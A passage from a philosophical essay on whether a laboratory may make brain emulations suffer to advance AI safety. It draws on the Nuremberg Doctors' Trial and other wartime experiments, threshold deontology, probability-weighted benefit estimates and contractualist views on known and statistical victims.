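The US military also used about 60,000 of its own servicemen to test masks, clothing and ointments against mustard gas, which blisters the skin and damages the lungs. Most received only a drop on the skin, but at least 4,000 entered gas chambers or contaminated areas, and many suffered burns. The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, published these figures in 1993. Recruiters had offered extra leave and sometimes described the work as testing summer clothing. Officers threatened some of the men who tried to back out. They also swore participants to secrecy, so many told neither their families nor their doctors for decades.

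At the University of Minnesota, the physiologist Ancel Keys wanted to find out how to feed starving civilians after the war. He had 36 conscientious objectors eat about half their normal diet for 24 weeks. They lost roughly a quarter of their weight and became weak, depressed and obsessed with food, and one cut off three of his fingers with an axe. The law required them to do civilian service, but they chose this experiment knowing they would go hungry.

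The Minnesota men were hungry for more than five times as long as a version in the standing case is in distress. Their experiment is easier to defend because they knew roughly what they were agreeing to and the researchers fed them again afterwards. The servicemen had also formally volunteered, but those who thought they were testing summer clothing had not agreed to be gassed.

### The emergency defence at Nuremberg

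The Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 1* covers the Doctors' Trial, in which American judges tried 23 people, 20 of them doctors, for criminal experiments and for killing sick and disabled people. Most of the defendants who had taken part in experiments pleaded military necessity or national emergency.

Robert Servatius made this argument most fully, in defense of Karl Brandt, Hitler's former surgeon and later a senior official over Germany's medical services. In his closing plea, which the Nuremberg Trials Project also publishes, Servatius said that only the state can decide what the community needs from its members. He argued that Germany had to protect its soldiers from epidemics, and its women and children from an expected gas attack, which would have required 45 million masks. He said the state could force convicts who refused to volunteer if the community would otherwise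 collapse. He added that American leaders had used the same reasoning when they dropped the atomic bomb, sacrificing hundreds of thousands of people to save their own soldiers.

Two other defendants claimed to have saved lives. Karl Gebhardt infected Polish women at the Ravensbrück camp to test sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. His lawyer argued that the women were already under sentence of death, so the experiments amounted to a pardon for those who survived. Waldemar Hoven, a camp doctor at Buchenwald, admitted to killing inmates but said they were informers. According to the summary in the Mazal Library record, he argued that if the informers had lived, they and the SS would have exterminated the political prisoners.

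Servatius put the hardest case to Andrew Ivy, an American physiologist and the prosecution's expert on medical ethics. In the Mazal Library extract, Servatius describes a city where plague is raging. A doctor has a drug that might stop it but must first test it on somebody, and the mayor offers a criminal condemned to death. Ivy answered that he would refuse. If doctors broke their code whenever it seemed to do good, he said, the public would eventually lose faith in medicine, and doctors would then be less able to help anyone.

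This is a poor answer if the whole city is about to die, because its people would not live long enough to lose faith. But Servatius's doctor has a much stronger case than the laboratory. The plague is already killing people, the drug exists, and a test on one person might show whether it works. The laboratory is worried about a catastrophe that may never happen, and would have to make 999 minds suffer before it had a working tool.

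Ivy's point about trust also applies to the laboratory, which wants the last emulation to help make AI safe. That emulation may find out what the staff did to its earlier versions. If the staff hid the truth, they would be relying on the judgement of someone they were deceiving.

### The prosecution's answer

According to the closing statement in the Mazal Library record, the prosecution held that consent separated criminal experiments from legitimate ones, and that the court need inquire no further if the subjects had not volunteered.

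Ivy had also testified that nothing could justify killing five people to save 300. In the part of the closing statement reproduced by the Nuremberg Trials Project, the prosecutor James McHaney called such trade-offs "Nazi mathematics". He said that every life has infinite value, so one life is worth as much as 300. But then a lifeboat crew would have no reason to rescue 300 people instead of one. Ivy's judgement doesn't depend on McHaney's claim because, as Quinn's argument suggests, killing five people can be harder to justify than failing to save 300, even though 300 deaths are worse than five.

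McHaney's reply to Gebhardt was much better. No court had tried the Polish women who testified, and nobody had told them that they were marked for death. A Polish prisoner who had arrived in the same month, and whom the doctors never experimented on, survived to testify. The camp executed at least six women who had survived the experiments. McHaney said that the women had faced both the experiment and execution, not one or the other.

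This reply is relevant to the laboratory, which might also say that its victims would otherwise have had nothing, and which also kills the ones that survive. The laboratory's claim is more accurate than Gebhardt's, but like the non-identity defence, it no longer helps once a version is running.

The comparison with American prisons was more awkward for the prosecution. Part of the answer was that concentration camps, unlike ordinary prisons, held people for being Jews, Slavs, Roma or political opponents, usually without a trial. In the Nuremberg Trials Project transcript, the prosecution argued that experimenting on such prisoners compounded the crime of imprisoning them. Ivy was willing to approve even dangerous experiments on condemned prisoners if they had volunteered, if animal tests had shown the experiment was necessary, and if qualified scientists avoided needless pain.

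These principles were less well established than Ivy suggested. *Martin Salgo and the Dawn of Patient Autonomy* notes that the United States had no written guidelines for human experiments before the American Medical Association approved the three that Ivy had proposed. According to Harkness, in *Nuremberg and the Issue of Wartime Experiments on US Prisoners*, when the defence criticised the Illinois research, Ivy encouraged the state's governor to appoint a committee on it and offered to be its chairman. The committee had not yet met when Ivy cited it in court.

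Servatius also had reason to doubt consent that prisoners give in exchange for money, cigarettes or a shorter sentence. *Stakeholder-engaged research is necessary across the criminal-legal spectrum* lists similar inducements in American prisons, including time away from abusive guards. Servatius concluded that "Voluntariness is a fiction, the emergency of the State hard reality". But if prisoners' consent is often doubtful, that is a reason to protect them better or stop using them, and it does not justify experimenting on people who have not consented at all. The defendants also could not claim that only foreigners believed in rules about consent, since Germany had issued its own guidelines for human experiments before the war and the camp doctors had ignored them.

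### The judgment and the Nuremberg Code

The judges found that no subject in the proven experiments had consented or been free to withdraw, and that every experiment had caused unnecessary suffering. They convicted 16 defendants and sentenced seven to death, including Brandt. The seven were executed on 2 June 1948, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum.

The judgment includes ten rules for legitimate experiments, now known as the Nuremberg Code. Leo Alexander, an American doctor who worked with the prosecution, had submitted six points in April 1947. According to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, the judges expanded them into ten. The first rule requires voluntary consent and makes no exception for emergencies.

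Under the sixth rule, the risk must never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem. This limits the risk of an experiment that meets the other nine rules. An important purpose does not make up for breaking them, so a laboratory would be wrong to read the sixth rule as accepting almost any risk when billions of lives are at stake. The standing case breaks several of the others, including the requirements that subjects be able to end the experiment when they cannot bear to go on and that the scientist be ready to stop it if injury or death becomes likely.

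The fifth rule forbids experiments that researchers have reason to expect will kill or disable someone, "except, perhaps," when the researchers also serve as subjects. Ivy had told the court that scientists should be willing to serve as subjects in studies that dangerous. In 1942, while studying how to make seawater drinkable, he had lived for three days on seawater and a little food. Researchers who share the risk show that they think the purpose is worth it, and they have a strong motive to be careful, but taking the risk themselves does not give them authority over anyone else.

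A scientist's willingness to experiment on himself can also mislead other people about the danger. Servatius argued that Brandt had good reason to think some experiments with phosgene, a poison gas, were harmless, because the scientist in charge wanted to try them on himself. Those experiments used 40 Russian prisoners of war and killed four.

The laboratory's director could try to satisfy the fifth rule by volunteering as the donor. This would show commitment, since mapping a brain destroys it. But the director's consent would not settle the matter any more than another donor's would.

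### What carries over to the laboratory

The laboratory's staff do not hate emulations, and this should affect what we think of them, but an experiment can be wrong without malice, as the mustard gas tests were. Even some Nuremberg defendants had misgivings. In May 1943 Gerhard Rose, an expert on tropical medicine, objected to the typhus experiments at Buchenwald, but in December he proposed another, which killed six men. The prosecution thought the objection made Rose more culpable, because it showed that he understood what he was doing. Similarly, engineers who are troubled by their work but start the next version anyway can hardly claim they didn't know it was wrong.

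The laboratory has more complete power over emulations than a camp doctor had over prisoners. Wilhelm Beiglböck, who made Roma prisoners drink seawater, claimed that they were volunteers. But he carried a pistol, and he tied one prisoner to a bed and taped his mouth shut to keep him from drinking fresh water. Laboratory staff could restrain an emulation by changing a setting, and nobody outside would see a struggle.

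Beiglböck also defended himself partly by calling the Roma "asocial", and the prisoners had nobody at Dachau to contradict him. Emulations would have no embassy to protest for them, and much of the public would say they were only software. The donor's relatives might object on their behalf, but a laboratory that wanted to avoid trouble could choose a donor with no relatives.

Secrecy made the wartime abuses easier. The commandant of Ravensbrück asked for the experiments there to stop, partly because he could not keep them secret. A laboratory might have legitimate reasons to keep its work confidential, such as to stop someone from stealing and copying a human mind. It could still show every run to outside reviewers, and if it refused, they would have good reason to suspect it.

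Germany had also started the war that its doctors called an emergency. In the builder variant, the laboratory cites a danger that it is helping to create. In the debugging variant, the danger comes from others, but the laboratory still gains money, prestige and control of a valuable technology if people accept that there is an emergency. The laboratory should not be the only judge of whether an emergency exists.

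Important differences favour the laboratory. Many of the prisoners came from countries that Germany was fighting, so their suffering helped the army that had attacked them, while preventing an AI catastrophe would help almost everybody. The laboratory's science may also be better. *History of Human Challenge Studies* says that much of the German and Japanese research on infections had no sound rationale and could not have led to the protective measures that supposedly justified it. Debugging an emulation could be careful work that produces a healthy one.

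The wartime doctors could have looked for volunteers, and the Minnesota starvation experiment shows that people will volunteer for a great deal of suffering if they believe in the cause. The laboratory cannot recruit a mind that does not exist yet. This is probably the best way to distinguish its case from the doctors', but it only explains why the laboratory has no consent, and the laboratory still has to justify going ahead without it.

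### When a rival would do worse

Someone who offers a lesser-evil justification admits that an act seriously harms someone but claims that the alternative was much worse. Bradley and Saad consider three that OpenMind might give for its treatment of Emma. First, if the company took the time to treat her well, less ethical rivals might capture the market and treat their own emulations even worse. Second, unsafe emulations might disempower humanity. Third, the benefits civilisation would lose through delay might outweigh the harm to Emma.

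Bradley and Saad reply that many atrocities began with people harming outsiders for the good of their own group, and that we rightly set a very high bar for harming some individuals to possibly benefit others. They therefore think we should start by doubting any claim that Emma must suffer for the greater good. Their argument is a reason to demand better evidence for such claims, but it cannot show that every one of them is false.

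Their objection to the argument about rivals is that if every company hurries because it expects the others to behave badly, the companies create the race they feared. There would be less of a race to worry about if they all ignored the argument.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two companies must each decide whether to take care or rush. If both take care, each gets a result worth 3, and if both rush, each gets 1. If only one rushes, it gets 2 and the careful one gets nothing. If a company thinks the chance that the other will rush is q, it can expect

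taking care: 3 × (1 − q)

rushing: 2 × (1 − q) + 1 × q

Taking care is better if q is less than one half. If both companies put q above one half, both rush, as each expected the other to. Each gets 1 when it could have had 3.

However, a company's fear of its rival may be justified. If the rival is certain to rush whatever OpenMind does, the fact that both would do better if both took care doesn't help OpenMind, which can control only its own choice. Bradley and Saad admit that their objection may not be decisive and that the ethics of technological races is difficult. They add that OpenMind, as the leader, has a special duty not to contribute to a dangerous race.

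A company that relies on this argument should at least be able to name the rival and explain why the two could not reach an agreement. It should also keep checking that the rival is still a threat. Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 there was good evidence that Germany was not close to building one, but almost all of them stayed on the project.

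Winning must also prevent the harm the company is worried about. If OpenMind mistreats Emma to finish first, and the rival still builds its own emulations, there are two sets of victims. The argument works only if the winner can stop the loser or persuade it to behave better.

### A real emergency

The laboratory's best reply is that some emergencies are real, even if governments and companies have often invented others. Suppose a new disease, which the laboratory did nothing to cause, is about to kill almost everyone. Only a human emulation could find a cure in time, and nobody can build one without running a single distressed version for an hour. Scientists with nothing to gain from the project have confirmed all this. Many people who believe in constraints would find it hard to insist that the laboratory must refuse. Bradley and Saad leave room for such a case, since they say aligning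 AI systems that merit moral consideration is not unjustifiable in principle.

The case of emulation research is much less clear. An AI catastrophe may not happen, an emulation may not prevent it, and other safety research could continue without one. Even if the danger were great enough to justify causing some distress, it would justify only as much as the work required. The emergency gives the laboratory no reason to delete a version that it could pause and save.

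Wars also end, but the risk from AI could last for decades. A consent requirement that the laboratory could ignore for that long would hardly protect anyone.

### Using the results

If the laboratory goes ahead when it shouldn't, researchers who had no part in the project may later have to decide whether to use its findings. Doctors have faced a similar question about the Dachau freezing experiments since the end of the Second World War.

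In a 1945 report that NOVA Online quotes, Leo Alexander described the Dachau observations as objective and accurate. He recommended that American air-sea rescue services immediately adopt rapid rewarming in hot water. Alexander later decided that the results were undependable, but the hypothermia researchers Robert Pozos and John Hayward have called the data useful.

The debate had been mainly about ethics until Berger (1990), in *Nazi Science*, examined the experiments as science and found critical shortcomings in their content and credibility. If that is right, doctors should not base treatment on them, whatever they think about using tainted data. The *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the article, had held that the studies violated human standards so grossly that nobody should trust them. *Nazi science* (1991), a letter to the journal, objected that the journal had printed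 data it wanted to ban. But it would be hard to show readers what was wrong with the data without describing them.

A cruel experiment can still produce accurate results. But cruel researchers may be more likely to lie or work carelessly, which is a reason to check what they report. Doctors can retest some findings ethically, for example by comparing ways of rewarming volunteers whom they have cooled only slightly.

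If a result is sound and could save lives, refusing to use it doesn't help the victims and may lead to someone else's death. The usual worry is that using it rewards the people who obtained it and encourages others to do the same. Whether it does depends largely on when the users become involved. A doctor who reads an old report has no influence over what happened at Dachau. But in Bradley and Saad's story, OpenMind has a huge backlog of orders for Emma before it releases her, and those customers are helping to pay for her training. Governments can also reward researchers afterwards, as the United States did when it gave the leaders of Japan's biological warfare programme immunity from prosecution in exchange for their results.

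The case for using the laboratory's notes is unusually strong because they would record which faults caused distress and how to repair them. If later engineers ignored the notes on principle, they might have to rediscover the same faults by making new minds suffer. It would be better to publish the notes, give the laboratory no profit from them, and say plainly how it obtained them.

The laboratory's main result, though, is the working emulation, which is a moral patient and not a set of data. It did no harm to the earlier versions and may be horrified to learn about them. Whoever takes over the project should keep it running if it wants to live, but should not make it work on AI safety unless it agrees.

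## How large and how likely the benefit must be

Most people who believe in constraints would let the laboratory cause an hour of distress to prevent the certain death of everyone on Earth. Far fewer would let it torment 1,000 minds to save 1,001 people. The standing case is harder to judge because the project is very unlikely to save anyone but might save billions of people.

### Constraints that give way

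An absolutist holds that no amount of good can justify violating a constraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* quotes Kant's remark "Better the whole people should perish" as the classic statement of this view. Absolutists get some support from the philosopher John Taurek, who argued that deaths do not add up, because nobody suffers any death but their own. If so, a million deaths are not a million times worse than one, and there may be no catastrophe big enough to be a problem for absolutism. But it would also follow that steering a trolley away from one person and into five is no worse than leaving it alone.

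The legal philosopher Michael Moore took a less rigid view in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989). As Alexander (2000) explains in *Deontology at the Threshold*, Moore thinks it is wrong to torture an innocent person to save two or three others from torture or death, but permissible and perhaps even obligatory if enough lives are at stake. Moore is mainly concerned with preventing horrors, and making comfortable people more comfortable counts for much less. A laboratory would therefore have a weak case if it defended its experiments by pointing to the wealth and convenience that emulations might bring.

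Shelly Kagan, who rejects constraints altogether, calls people who accept such thresholds "moderates." Moderates still differ from utilitarians, who would harm one person to save two from the same harm.

The threshold could be the same for every constraint or could rise with the seriousness of the wrong. A rising threshold seems more sensible, since it should take less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. It would also let us set a higher threshold for the measurement variant than for the debugging variant, if using distress as a means is the worse wrong. We could likewise set a higher threshold for a run that lasts a month than for one that staff stop after a minute.

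### Choosing the number

Alexander's main objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. If torture becomes permissible once it would save 1,000 people, why isn't the threshold 900 or 2,000? Anthony Ellis raises a similar problem in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, which separates the demand to produce as much value as possible from the sense that there are some things we ought not to do. If the two can't be measured in a common unit, it is hard to see what could determine when one outweighs the other.

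Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, replies to the charge that thresholds are a desperate attempt to save deontology from absurd results. On Moore's account, we have an obligation not to harm people and another to prevent harm, and the more stringent one prevails. The obligation to prevent harm becomes more stringent as the number of people in danger grows, and the threshold is the point where it outweighs the obligation not to harm. This explains why there should be a threshold, but not where it lies in the laboratory's case.

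Another common reply is that many sensible distinctions have no exact boundary. A person should break a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to save a life, but not to save a few pence, and nobody can name the exact sum that would justify breaking it. Utilitarians have the same difficulty when they compare headaches with broken legs. So imprecision is a poor reason to reject thresholds. However, the difference between a threshold of 10 and one of 100 is too large for a laboratory choosing between them to dismiss as imprecision.

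Surveys do not settle how large the benefit must be either. In *Beyond killing one to save five*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked 110 people whether a man should carry out a plan that saves people from a terrorist attack by killing bystanders, with each participant reading one version. Twenty-seven per cent favoured killing 99 people to save 100, 48 per cent favoured killing one to save two, and 80 per cent favoured killing one to save 100. Absolutists would reject all three plans and utilitarians would accept all three, so about half of the participants seem to have had a threshold in between. In a follow-up, responses were similar for killing one to save two, 10 to save 20 and 100 to save 200, which suggests that people care about the ratio of lives saved to lives lost and not the difference.

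But these answers depend heavily on how researchers describe the case. In Caviola and colleagues' vaccine dilemma, most people said no number of lives saved would make it right to sacrifice the ten humans.

Alexander also worries that people could manipulate the threshold. Suppose it is 1,000 lives and 999 people are in danger. If you drag one more person into danger, you may kill an innocent person to save all 1,000, including the one you dragged in. It is very odd that endangering one person could make it permissible to kill another.

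The laboratory in the builder variant can do this. Its own work on general AI makes a catastrophe more likely, which makes a safe emulation more valuable and its experiments easier to justify. A defender of thresholds can avoid this result by refusing to count any danger that the laboratory created or could remove by stopping. That seems right anyway, because someone who sets fire to a house should not be able to use the fire to justify breaking a neighbour's arm while fetching water.

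### Whether something gentler would do

Even a benefit above the threshold does not justify a harm if the laboratory could get the same benefit with less harm. If you can stop a trolley with a brake, saving the five people on the track does not justify pushing someone in front of it. Courts commonly apply the same requirement to defendants who plead necessity.

The laboratory has to keep each run as harmless as it can, and it also has to compare the whole project with other ways of making AI safer. The $29 billion it would spend on computing could instead pay senior professionals, at $200 an hour, for about 145 million hours, or more than 70,000 working years. One emulation running at five times human speed could hardly do as much.

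The laboratory would therefore have to name a task that only an emulation could do. It might propose studying human values in a working mind whose every state engineers can inspect. But researchers can already interview living people and run experiments with their consent, and AI systems that have learned from human writing contain a good deal of information about what people value. An emulation might add something to this, and the laboratory may count only that addition as a benefit.

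A rich enough sponsor would not have to choose between the emulation and the 70,000 years of work, because it could pay for both. But that work would probably leave less for the emulation to contribute.

### Two rules and an estimate

Suppose the laboratory has met this requirement. One way to set the threshold is a ratio rule, which allows it to harm n victims only if the expected number of deaths it averts is at least t times as large:

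N × p ≥ t × n

Here N is the number of people in danger, p is how much the project lowers the probability that they all die, and t is the threshold.

A stricter alternative is a likelihood rule, which requires that the threatened harm be very large and that the act be reasonably likely to avert it. A huge N therefore cannot make up for a tiny p, as it can under the ratio rule.

A 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition gives a rough figure for p. It estimates how much an extra $100 million for emulation research, spent before general AI arrives, would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, by multiplying three numbers:

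0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000003

The 0.01 is the chance that the circumstances will be right. It is the product of a 10 per cent chance that emulations would be useful for safety in principle and a 10 per cent chance that, if so, governments would manage to halt other work on general AI while somebody built the emulations.

The 0.003 is the chance that the money would matter in time. The memo assumes that $100 million would bring emulation forward by about 0.3 months, which helps only if the halt would have collapsed during exactly that interval. Suppose the halt has the same chance h of collapsing each month and an emulation takes 12 months to build. The chance that the extra 0.3 months makes the difference is then approximately

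0.3 × h × e^(−12h)

This figure is small if the halt is very stable, because the emulation would arrive anyway, and also if the halt is very unstable, because it would collapse long before the emulation arrived. The figure peaks at about 0.9 per cent when h is one in 12. The memo uses 0.3 per cent because the real timing is unlikely to be so favourable.

The 0.1 represents a reduction of ten percentage points in the risk of catastrophe if emulations arrive in time and the circumstances are right. This is a generous estimate and little more than a guess.

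The product is 3 in a million. If the catastrophe would kill all roughly 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths averted is about 25,000, or 25 for each of the 1,000 versions.

The ratio rule allows the laboratory to go ahead if t = 10, which requires at least 10,000 expected deaths averted, but not if t = 100, which requires 100,000. Both thresholds seem reasonable, and nothing in the debate over them shows which is correct.

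The laboratory's case looks even stronger if we count days of distress instead of victims. The versions suffer for 30,000 days in total, or 1.2 days for each expected death averted. Many people would put up with that much distress to save a stranger.

The likelihood rule suggests the opposite. The laboratory is certain to hurt 1,000 minds, and its chance of saving anyone from AI by doing so is 0.0003 per cent, slightly lower than the chance of tossing 18 heads in a row. That is too low to count as "reasonably likely", even without an exact definition of the phrase.

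Necessity also reduces the figure of 25,000 expected deaths prevented. By common estimates, charities that hand out mosquito nets can save a life for roughly $5,000, so giving them $100 million would save about 20,000 people without hurting anyone. If the laboratory may count only the deaths its project would prevent beyond those 20,000, the benefit falls to 5,000 expected deaths prevented, or five for each version, and the project fails even with t = 10.

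The ratio rule can also come to permit a project that it originally forbade. Suppose t is 100, and the laboratory starts anyway. After 750 failures, only 250 versions remain, and finishing the project would still avert an expected 25,000 deaths. That is 100 for each remaining victim, so the rule now allows the laboratory to continue. A director who foresaw this could get permission by ignoring the rule for long enough. We could count past victims too, but that might forbid running the last version even when one more month of distress would secure the whole benefit. It might be better to let the work continue under somebody else, so that nobody gains control of an emulation by starting when they shouldn't have.

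### What the estimate measures

The memo's figure is an estimate of what extra money would add to a field that would probably reach human emulation eventually, not of what the standing laboratory would achieve by running 1,000 versions. The memo also does not address whether emulations have moral status or would bring new dangers.

We also can't scale the figure up to the laboratory's $29 billion. By the memo's estimates, $1 billion would bring emulation forward by 0.5 months and cut the risk by 5 in a million, so ten times the money would buy less than twice the benefit.

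If the world would have no useful emulation in time without this laboratory, the factor of 0.003 no longer applies. The benefit is larger still if the laboratory already knows that emulations are useful and that governments have halted other work. The figures below still use the memo's assumed ten-point cut in risk and the 1,000 versions.

| Laboratory's situation | Cut in risk | Expected deaths averted | For each version |
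|---|---|---|---|
| It speeds up the field slightly | 3 in a million | 25,000 | 25 |
| It makes all the difference, but the circumstances may be wrong | 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 million | 8,200 |
| It makes all the difference, and the circumstances are right | 1 in 10 | 820 million | 820,000 |

Even a demanding ratio rule would allow the project in the second and third rows. The likelihood rule would still forbid it in the second, but might allow it in the third, where the chance of saving everyone is one in ten. The laboratory could learn much of this before it starts, so it has a strong reason to wait. But an emulation project begun only after a halt might finish too late, so waiting would give up some of the benefit.

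### Whether a small chance can justify a certain harm

Experiments suggest that many people accept something like the likelihood rule. In one scenario from Ryazanov and colleagues, a missile is heading towards a house, and Bob can destroy it with a rocket whose explosion will kill people in a field below. The researchers varied the chance that the missile would hit the house and adjusted the number of people inside, so that the expected ratio of lives saved to lives lost stayed the same. For example, Bob might kill four people to save five from certain death, or kill four to save 500 from a 1 per cent chance of death. This is how the 603 participants answered across all the ratios:

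| Chance that the people in the house would otherwise die | Thought Bob should fire |
|---|---|
| 100% | 84% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 20% | 66% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 1% | 40% |

In a separate experiment with 616 participants, the missile was certain to hit, but it was uncertain whether Bob's rocket would kill anyone. This time the probabilities made no clear difference. People judged a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 much as they judged the certainty of killing one. They seemed willing to multiply numbers by probabilities when thinking about harm, but not when thinking about the benefit meant to justify it.

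The lowest chance of saving anyone in these experiments was 1 per cent, more than 3,000 times the laboratory's 3 in a million. The victims in the field also died as a side effect, so support might have been even lower if Bob had needed their deaths. But people often prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same expected value when only money is involved, and their reluctance to bet on a small chance of doing good could be the same aversion to risk.

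*Action, Deontology, and Risk* (Tenenbaum 2017) gives a principled reason not to multiply probabilities by values. Multiplying makes sense if the aim of morality is to produce as much of something as possible, as an investor tries to make as much money as possible. People who believe in constraints do not think morality has that aim, so they need some other reason to treat a small chance of a large benefit like a large chance of a smaller one.

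Tenenbaum imagines a driver taking food to a famine. The quick route crosses fields where children too short for the driver to see may be playing. If children often run there, the driver must take the slow road, even though the food may arrive too late. If it is harvest time and the children almost certainly aren't there, the driver should cross. Tenenbaum accepts that the chances matter and that, other things equal, an act is easier to justify the more likely it is to work. But we can't work out from this how much larger a benefit must be to make up for being less likely.

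Tenenbaum thinks risk changes what kind of act a person is performing. On this view, a driver who is nearly sure to reach starving people with food is delivering food to them. The laboratory would be tormenting 1,000 minds to give humanity a very slightly better chance, and could not honestly describe that as saving humanity.

What the likelihood rule permits depends on how we group acts, which is also the problem with a limit on risk in the case of the two skiers. A thousand projects might each be too unlikely to help, yet together have a good chance of helping. This matters less for emulation because the projects' chances are not independent. They all depend on the same 1 per cent chance that the circumstances will be right, and on the memo's numbers, no amount of extra work could cut the risk by more than 1 in 1,000 without better circumstances.

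### Known and statistical victims

People will spend a fortune to rescue a trapped miner, even if the same money spent on safety equipment would save several other miners in later years. The trapped miner is a known victim, while the others are statistical victims, whom nobody can name in advance. Each version of the emulation is more like the trapped miner, because once the staff start it, that particular mind is certain to suffer. If the project never happens, a person outside the laboratory loses only a 3-in-a-million chance of being saved, roughly the risk of dying on a drive of a few hundred miles.

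In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends treating these differently. Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon hold that an act is wrong if nobody could justify it to each person affected. They compare people's objections one at a time rather than adding them together. Frick thinks the comparison should use each person's prospects given what we know when we act.

In Frick's main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a permanent limp. Another would give each child a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. About 1,000 children would die, but a parent who cared only about their own child might well choose the second vaccine, so Frick thinks we can justify it to everyone. But if we already knew which 1,000 children it would fail to protect, those children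 would have a much stronger objection than anyone facing a limp, and we should choose the first vaccine.

Judged this way, the laboratory's project fails for any value of t. A version can object that it is certain to suffer a month of distress, which is a stronger objection than anyone alive has to losing a 3-in-a-million chance. Billions of people would lose the same chance, but Frick does not add their objections together.

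If the laboratory's victims came from the same group as its beneficiaries, everyone in that group could have better prospects if the laboratory went ahead. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* describes a case from the philosopher Kacper Kowalczyk in which three people are shut in identical suitcases, two on a railway track and one on a footbridge above it. If you push the suitcase off the bridge, it will stop a train and save the two people below. You don't know who is in which suitcase, so pushing raises each person's chance of survival from one in three to two in three. All three would want you to push, though a constraint against killing seems to forbid it.

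If the laboratory chose its 1,000 victims by lottery from everyone on Earth, each of us would have a 1 in 8.2 million chance of a month of distress and then death, in exchange for a cut in risk about 25 times as large, so everyone's prospects would improve. Frick considers a similar lottery that drafts people for harsh medical experiments. He rejects it because we must be able to justify every stage of a plan, and once the lottery has picked somebody, that person can object to what comes next. This restriction seems sensible, although it makes pushing a suitcase with someone inside look acceptable mainly because we never find out who that person is.

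The flawed versions are in a worse position than anyone in either lottery. None of them ever had a chance of benefiting, so the laboratory cannot say that the arrangement was a good bet for them.

### Prospects or outcomes

Some contractualists object that Frick's approach depends too much on what we know, and would rather compare how people actually fare. The second vaccine fails to protect about 1,000 children whether or not a doctor has a list of their names, and doctors who wanted to use it would have a reason not to make the list.

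*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises another problem. Most of us think people harmed by a useful but risky practice should receive some compensation. But if all that matters is that the risk was acceptable to them beforehand, it is hard to explain why we owe them anything.

The approach can also fail to count a large number of deaths. Suppose a medical experiment on 1,000 emulations would produce a drug that cuts everyone's risk of dying from a common disease by 3 in a million. If those risks are independent, the drug is practically certain to save about 25,000 people, whereas a 3-in-a-million cut in the risk from AI would probably save nobody. No individual gains more from the drug than from the cut in AI risk, so Frick's comparison treats the two projects alike. Someone who judges by outcomes or accepts the likelihood rule can distinguish them.

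The comparison also shows that the victims of an AI catastrophe would differ from ordinary statistical victims. We don't know whether there will be any, but if the catastrophe killed everyone, we would know who they were.

In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska judges by outcomes but still gives known victims priority. The principle in the title is that we should treat two cases alike if their expected losses are the same. Zameska replies that contractualism is about what we can justify to actual people, so an objection that we know some real person will have should take priority over one that may belong to nobody. If the laboratory goes ahead, somebody will certainly be in version 412's position, but almost certainly nobody will be in the position of a person whom only this project could save. So on Zameska's view, judging by outcomes instead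 of prospects does not justify the laboratory's project.

### Counting future generations

The sums so far include only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent future people from existing. If there would otherwise be a trillion future people, a 3-in-a-million cut in the risk is worth 3 million expected lives, or 3,000 for each version, and the project passes the ratio rule even with t = 1,000. If there would be a quadrillion, the cut is worth 3 million expected lives for each version. With t = 100, the rule would then allow the laboratory to torment 30 million minds for the same cut in risk.

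With numbers this large, the threshold no longer restrains anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that tiny chances of astronomically good outcomes can dominate decisions, just as tiny chances of violating a weighty constraint can. The likelihood rule avoids this problem because adding people to the future doesn't change the chance of success, which stays at 3 in a million.

Contractualists have another reason to resist these sums. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, explains that under contractualism the strength of each person's claim depends largely on how much that person stands to gain. This makes reducing existential risk look less urgent to contractualists than to people who add up expected lives. People who will never exist if humanity dies out are even harder to include, because there would be nobody to whom we owed a justification.

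The laboratory would also have trouble combining this argument with its claim that creating a version does no harm. If never existing is not worse for a person than existing, future people lose nothing by never being born, and the laboratory cannot count them as victims of extinction. If it instead says that more happy lives make a world better, even if better for nobody in particular, it must accept that 82 more years of distress make a world worse in the same way, and give up its claim that creating the versions was harmless.

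A longer future might also contain more victims. If the first working emulation leads companies to make billions of others and treat them as OpenMind treats Emma, the future people in the calculation would include those emulations. The laboratory would need reason to think their lives would be good before counting them as a benefit.

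## Who is responsible, and for what

A threshold determines at most whether the laboratory may run its experiments, not how far anyone is to blame or what they owe afterwards. A driver who scrapes a parked car while rushing a dying passenger to hospital has done nothing wrong, but still owes the car's owner for the damage. A nurse who gives a patient the right drug while hoping that it will kill has done what a good nurse would do, but still deserves blame. Markoč (2016) defends a strong separation between blame and permissibility, arguing that our intentions can expose us to praise or blame but never make an act permissible or forbidden.

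### How much blame

Quinn's reply to Rachels's bathtub example showed that violating a right that is harder to override is not always more blameworthy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn thought blame depends mainly on the violator's motive and the harm they could expect.

Suppose an engineer who is terrified of AI trusts a bad estimate and starts version 412 of a brain emulation, believing that it may help save billions of people. Starting it may be wrong, but the engineer deserves less blame than a colleague who does the same work for a bonus, and perhaps less than a rich donor who could pay for harmless safety research but doesn't bother.

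Quinn mentioned expected harm when discussing blame for violating a right, and people who refuse to take part may not be violating one. If the project would avert an expected 25,000 deaths, the expected loss from refusing is far greater than the 82 years of distress the project would cause. But the people whom a catastrophe would kill have at most a right to help, which is more easily overridden than a right not to be harmed, especially when helping means tormenting someone else. If it is overridden here, someone who refuses for the emulations' sake violates nobody's right, however large the expected loss.

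### Why the researchers seem to answer for more

Once an engineer starts a run, the emulation can suffer without anyone else making a decision. By version 412, the engineer also knows what will happen. An AI catastrophe would require a company to build an unsafe system, investors to pay for it and governments to let it continue. The people who declined the emulation project would only have left others without a tool that might have helped.

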